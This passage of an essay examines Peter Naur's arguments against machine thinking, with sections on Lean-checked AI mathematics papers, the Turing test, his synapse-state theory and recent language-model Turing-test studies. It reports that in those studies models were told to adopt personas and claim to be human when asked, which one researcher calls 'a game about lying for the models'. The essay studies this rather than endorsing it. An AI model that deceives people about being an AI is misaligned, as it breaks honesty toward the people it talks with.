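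However, a trained network is still a program, and each of its steps is a simple calculation. Together, its connection strengths amount to an exact criterion for whether two photographs show the same person. The criterion is millions of numbers long, and no person could write it or apply it by looking at a face. Naur was probably right that people cannot state such criteria, but wrong if he meant that no exact procedure could capture the similarity. He could reply that the network sometimes disagrees with us, but people also disagree with each other about faces, and he claimed much more than that rules would make some mistakes.

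Faces are an easy case in that each photograph shows a definite person, so developers know which answers are right. Naur was more interested in whether a new requirement resembles something that a program already does, and here there is often no agreed answer to train on. The coding agents that Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel tested often left code duplicated because they did not recognise what two disguised pieces had in common. This shows a weakness in those agents, but it is weak evidence for a limit in principle, given how much training has improved face recognition by machines.

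### Proofs that a computer checks

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The results came from an internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

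Naur held that to reason or grasp a proof, a person needs an immediate understanding of the premises, how they connect, and the whole pattern by which they support the conclusion. This may well be true of people, but a model can now find a proof, and Lean can confirm that it is correct, before any person has understood it.

Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and subtraction never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. The statement that (a − b) + b = a for all natural numbers is therefore false, since (2 − 3) + 3 is 3. No proof of it will pass the check, so the author will discover the mistake. A misstated theorem that happens to be true is more troublesome, because the author then gets a correct proof of a statement they didn't intend.

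A formal theorem can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes Xena's finding that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the full result. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

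Naur had made the general point in 1985, when he wrote that whether a specification fits the matters it is supposed to describe "can only be ascertained intuitively". He was right that a formal proof cannot settle this, because the matters themselves are not in formal notation, but that does not mean only people can judge it. If the code for the other 250 or so theorems matches the statements in the papers, AI has already translated ordinary mathematical language into Lean successfully many times. Xena recommends that readers run certain tests on AI-generated code before relying on it, and adds that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically.

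In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI in mathematics, but they warn against rushing to formalise everything because they think doing it badly could cause lasting damage. Formalisation also raises the question of what mathematicians get from a proof. Naur observed that someone may accept every step of a proof and still fail to grasp its conclusion. With Lean, a mathematician can be sure of a theorem without reading the steps.

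## "Thinking and Turing's Test": Naur's case against machine thinking

Peter Naur took up the question of whether machines can think in *Thinking and Turing's test* (1986), an essay in *BIT*, the Nordic computing journal he had co-edited since 1960. He was answering Alan Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed what people now call the Turing test.

### The imitation game

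Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" too unclear to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, while she tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. The machine would do well if it fooled interrogators as often as the man had. He predicted that in about fifty years machines would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

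### Thinking as something that goes on

This account of the essay follows Naur's summary in his award lecture. Naur rejected Turing's whole argument, mainly because he thought Turing mistakenly saw thinking as "something done by somebody or something". He opposed this notion with what William James had called the first fact of psychology, that thinking goes on.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compared thinking with the weather. English speakers say "it rains" without supposing that anybody does the raining, and he thought "it thinks" would be the simplest way to state the fact of thinking. The stream of thought is continuous, and no state in it ever returns exactly. Naur gave the example of thinking of his mother. She was the same person each time, but the thought was different because other things surrounded her at its edges, which James called the fringe. Attention jumps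 from one thing to another about once a second, and whatever held it lingers and weakens for another twenty to forty seconds.

If this is what thinking is, Turing's game examines only the products of thinking. Someone can think for an hour and write nothing, or answer a question politely while thinking about something else.

Others had objected to Turing on similar grounds. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), Turing's Manchester colleague Wolfe Mays wrote that people think and will because they sense and feel, and that discussing thinking in the abstract hides this. A reviewer of Naur's essay found its analysis of Turing exhaustive and pertinent, but thought that Naur had strayed from Turing's aim and that his alternative was not convincing.

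### The reviews and the 1988 talk

Naur came to the essay partly through reviewing books. In February 1985 *Computing Reviews* printed his four-page review of a book by Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park and became one of Britain's leading AI researchers. Sveinsdottir and Frøkjær cite this review and the Turing essay together as Naur's critique of the idea that the mind follows rules as an information processor does.

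Yoav Shoham's book, which Naur reviewed in January 1989, was about getting programs to reason about change. Suppose someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a target. People conclude that the shot goes off. A logic that only minimizes the number of abnormal events also allows that the gun became unloaded during the wait. Shoham's solution was to prefer the account in which anything abnormal happens as late as possible. Naur, who had learned from Russell to do without causes in science, presumably had little sympathy for a project that gave causes such a large part in a machine's knowledge.

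In the lecture, Naur said that the books he had reviewed in this area all relied on confused notions, using words such as "knowledge", "intelligence" and "concept" that "denote nothing clearly". That may be true, but a field can make progress with unclear words. Astronomers calculated Pluto's orbit for decades without an agreed definition of "planet".

Naur went further in a 1988 talk, where he complained that psychologists and computer scientists cite each other for the computer model of the mind. Frisendal quotes him as calling the idea that mental activity is like a computer's "a derailment of the understanding". The complaint about citations is only partly fair. Newell and Simon compared their programs step by step with records of people thinking aloud as they solved problems, which is evidence from outside computer science. But the problems were mostly puzzles, such as proofs in logic,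 and involve only a small part of what James described.

### Whether a mistake about thinking undermines the test

An experiment can show whether a machine can pass for a person, even if Turing was wrong about thinking. Naur's objection applies to the further inference that a machine that passes the test is thinking, but his summary doesn't separate this inference from the question of whether a machine can pass.

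Turing did want to take that step. Proudfoot (2020) points out in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* that he called the game a "criterion" for thinking. Most readers have taken him for a behaviourist who held that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. Naur rejects that view because he thinks behaviour and the stream of thought are different things. Some philosophers instead treat passing the test as evidence that the machine processes information much as people do. Naur could call such evidence weak, but he would then have to discuss how weak it is, and could not dismiss the argument as invalid from the start.

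Proudfoot rejects both interpretations. She draws on a 1948 report in which Turing described an earlier version of the game. In that version, a poor chess player faces either another poor player or someone working through a chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing wrote in the report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot concludes that he treated intelligence somewhat like colour. On this view, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator who may ask about almost anything, just as a tomato is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light.

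If Proudfoot is right, Turing made no claim about what goes on inside the machine, so he cannot have been wrong about it. Turing said only that passing the test is enough for thinking, not that it is necessary, so Naur could not refute him by pointing out that people think even when no one is there to judge them. Naur would need an example of a machine that convinces its judges without thinking, and whether such a machine is possible is the point in dispute.

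Proudfoot also argues that Turing did not believe the mind is a computer. If so, Naur criticized the wrong person in that part of his critique. Goncalves (2020), in a doctoral thesis, treats the game as a thought experiment and Turing as a realist about the claim that thinking machines will exist. This reading helps Naur, because if Turing was making a claim about what machines will really do, it is reasonable to ask what he meant by thinking.

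Even if James was right that thinking goes on without anybody doing it, it may go on in machines, just as combustion goes on in engines as well as in forest fires. If anything, James's point makes a thinking machine easier to imagine, because nobody has to show that the machine is someone who does the thinking. James did add that every thought tends to belong to a personal consciousness, and Naur could argue that machines have none, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

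### Language models take the test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran Turing's game with language models in 2025. A judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decided which was the person, according to PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The conversations lasted five minutes, and nearly 300 people took part. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young internet user, but only 36% of the time without this persona.

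Judges mistook ELIZA, a 1960s program that uses simple rules to turn people's remarks back into questions, for a human 23% of the time. They therefore identified it correctly 77% of the time, not far above the 70% in Turing's prediction, so a five-minute test with ordinary judges is evidently not very demanding.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which has less training text than English and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They let ChatGPT write its own instructions for passing as a person. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the person correctly, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few games, the result does not rule out that judges can tell the difference about two times in three.

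In 23 exchanges, judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, and they were right in only 2. Naur had said in his 1988 talk that computers were "painfully poor at doing that which human beings are good at", and chatting in colloquial Finnish is surely one of those things. Judges who relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and feelings, did only slightly better than chance. Those who relied on signs of bodily experience were right half the time, though there were only 14 such cases. A judge who wanted to know whether a stream of thought was going on would probably ask about memories, feelings and bodily experience.

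A judge may fail to tell a machine from a person because the texts contain no clues or because she misses them. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. They collected answers from people and models to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and asked more than 3,800 people to tell the human answers from the models'. People did better than chance, but they found GPT-5's answers harder to spot than GPT-4's. A simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors, punctuation and length was still about 92% accurate on GPT-5's answers, so people were missing many of the available clues. Such clues are not evidence about whether a machine thinks, since a thinking machine could also use unusual punctuation.

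Machines are easier to identify when they speak. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports tests in which judges took the most successful system in English for a person 37.8% of the time, compared with 86.7% for real speakers.

Passing the Turing test would not have convinced Naur that a machine thinks. If thinking is what happens between the question and the answer, even many convincing answers cannot show whether it took place. A pass shows that a judge mistook one source of text for another. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* quotes Jones as calling the test "a game about lying for the models", and the model in the Finnish test had instructions to say it was human if asked.

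Turing had foreseen this objection. He replied that we cannot observe other people's thoughts either, and that out of politeness we normally assume everyone thinks. Naur could answer that we have a better reason than politeness, because other people have nervous systems like ours. But he would then have to explain what about a nervous system matters, and he did so only after the 1992 collection.

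### The later work: habits, words and philosophers

According to Naur's summary in the lecture, *Knowing and the Mystique of Logic and Rules* (1995) describes knowing in terms of habits that guide a person's stream of consciousness. In 1985 he had said that reasoning rests on intuition, and he could now trace intuition to habit. He also held that the rules of a language describe styles of speaking and play no part in how people produce or understand speech.

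Children's mistakes seem to count against this, but a neural network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained in 1986 suggests that something like habit can produce behaviour that looks as if it follows rules. Many English-speaking children say "goed", which they have probably never heard from an adult, as if they were applying a rule for the past tense. The network made the same kind of mistake, although nobody had given it a rule.

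In 1995, Naur disagreed with the psychologist George Miller about word meaning. Miller wanted a program to use a word's linguistic context to choose between its possible senses, and admitted that nobody understood well how people do this. Naur replied that people don't choose between senses. He held that a word's meaning comes up in each person's stream of thought through habitual associations, and usually lasts only for that conversation, as with "he" or "she". Today's language models compute a new set of numbers for each word from the words around it, rather than picking a sense from a list. In this respect they are closer to Naur's description than to Miller's, but they acquired the ability largely from linguistic contexts, and Naur thought it hopeless to describe what people do with language in terms of such contexts.

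By this time Naur had also turned against philosophy. In his *Antiphilosophical Dictionary* (2001) he complained about philosophers' lack of evidence, citing statements by Descartes, Heidegger, Wittgenstein, Russell and Ryle. Yet he had taken his view of science from Russell, and his notion of a theory and a version of the rule regress from Ryle. Most of his 1985 account of programming can stand without Ryle, because its two programming cases do not depend on him. The regress is harder for Naur to keep, because it is a purely logical argument of the sort he now distrusted.

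### Mozart's birthday

Naur's final answer to the computer model was his synapse-state theory. He pictured the nervous system as a large number of nodes with neurons and synapses between them. Each node corresponds to something the person is acquainted with, such as Mozart. The synapse between each pair of nodes conducts poorly at first, improves each time both nodes are active together, and loses that improvement over years of disuse. Other synapses connect the nodes to the senses and the muscles.

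Naur illustrated the theory with the question "When was Mozart's birthday?" The sound of the name excites the listener's node for Mozart through synapses that earlier hearings have made conductive. A special synapse then gives that node a strong boost for about a second, which is Naur's account of attention. Another gives it a boost that fades over about twenty seconds, so Mozart is still in mind when the question ends. The node for "birthday" becomes active in the same way.

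The nodes for Mozart and "birthday" each pass excitation to whatever the person associates with them. Mozart leads to Salzburg, Salieri, symphonies and 1756, while "birthday" leads to birth, dates and 1756. Suppose each connection delivers one unit of excitation and a node needs more than one to attract attention. Only 1756 receives two units, so attention moves there, and synapses leading to the speech muscles let the person say "seventeen fifty-six". Naur concluded that answering the question involves no "language processing" and no container called memory.

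The example works because the answer is something that both ideas have in common. "Did Salieri outlive Mozart?" and "Did Mozart outlive Salieri?" excite the same nodes but have opposite answers. The node that became active earlier will have faded a little more, so the two patterns differ slightly, but Naur did not explain how this could reverse the answer. A reader commenting on *Peter Naur's Turing Award speech* (2007), a blogger's report of the lecture as Naur gave it in Copenhagen, agreed that brains are nothing like computers but called Naur's model "unpublishably primitive".

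### Plasticity and simulation

Naur held that thinking depends on the plasticity of the nervous system, meaning that its elements change with use, and that computers "have no plastic elements". His own figures make it possible to check whether this rules out a computer version of his theory. He estimated that there are about 100,000 nodes. If every pair has a synapse, the number of synapses is

100,000 × 99,999 ÷ 2 = 4,999,950,000,

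or about 5 billion. (Naur said of the order of 10 billion, which is the figure if each pair counts twice.) A program that stores the state of each synapse as a two-byte number needs about 10 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of many laptops. If 100 nodes are active at once, the program has to strengthen 4,950 connections and pass on excitation along about 10 million. An ordinary processor can do this in well under a second.

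Naur may have meant that the computer's circuits stay the same throughout, but the stored numbers change with use and serve the function he assigned to synapses. The computer scientist Lemire made the basic objection in *Turing award recipient tears apart artificial intelligence* when the lecture appeared. He did not see why a Turing machine could not model the neural system. He was concerned about whether the calculation would take too long or accumulate numerical errors. That is a serious concern for a human brain, with something like 100 trillion synapses, but hardly for Naur's model.

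The idea of simulating such a system was also old. *A Synapse-State Theory of Mental Life*, Naur's 2004 paper, opens with a passage from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed in 1949 that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. Nathaniel Rochester and colleagues at IBM programmed a version of Hebb's theory on a computer in 1956. In the 1948 report with the chess game, Turing had described networks of simple units that learn by changing their connections.

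Modern neural networks also learn this way. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion connection strengths, 35 times the number of synapses in Naur's model. Developers usually fix these strengths before they release a model, whereas a person's habits go on changing with every conversation. Naur could point to this difference, but developers can continue the training whenever they choose.

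A better reply for Naur is that simulating a process is not the same as undergoing it, just as a simulated storm makes nobody wet. In his theory, experience happens when nodes connected to the senses become active, and a feeling of admiration for Mozart arises when muscles tighten and sense cells in them respond. A program that only calculates these events might contain no experience. But a simulated calculator really does add, and answering a question about Mozart seems more like adding than like getting wet. Naur's theory leaves open whether feeling admiration is also like adding.

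Accepting this reply also means giving up Naur's claim at the end of the lecture, which was that computing is no use for describing human thinking, not that computers lack experience. A simulation can be an excellent description without being the thing it describes. Naur's own orbit program for the EDSAC described continuous motion in separate numerical steps, and astronomers could still use its results to know where to look. If the synapse-state theory is correct, a program could describe thinking in the same sense.
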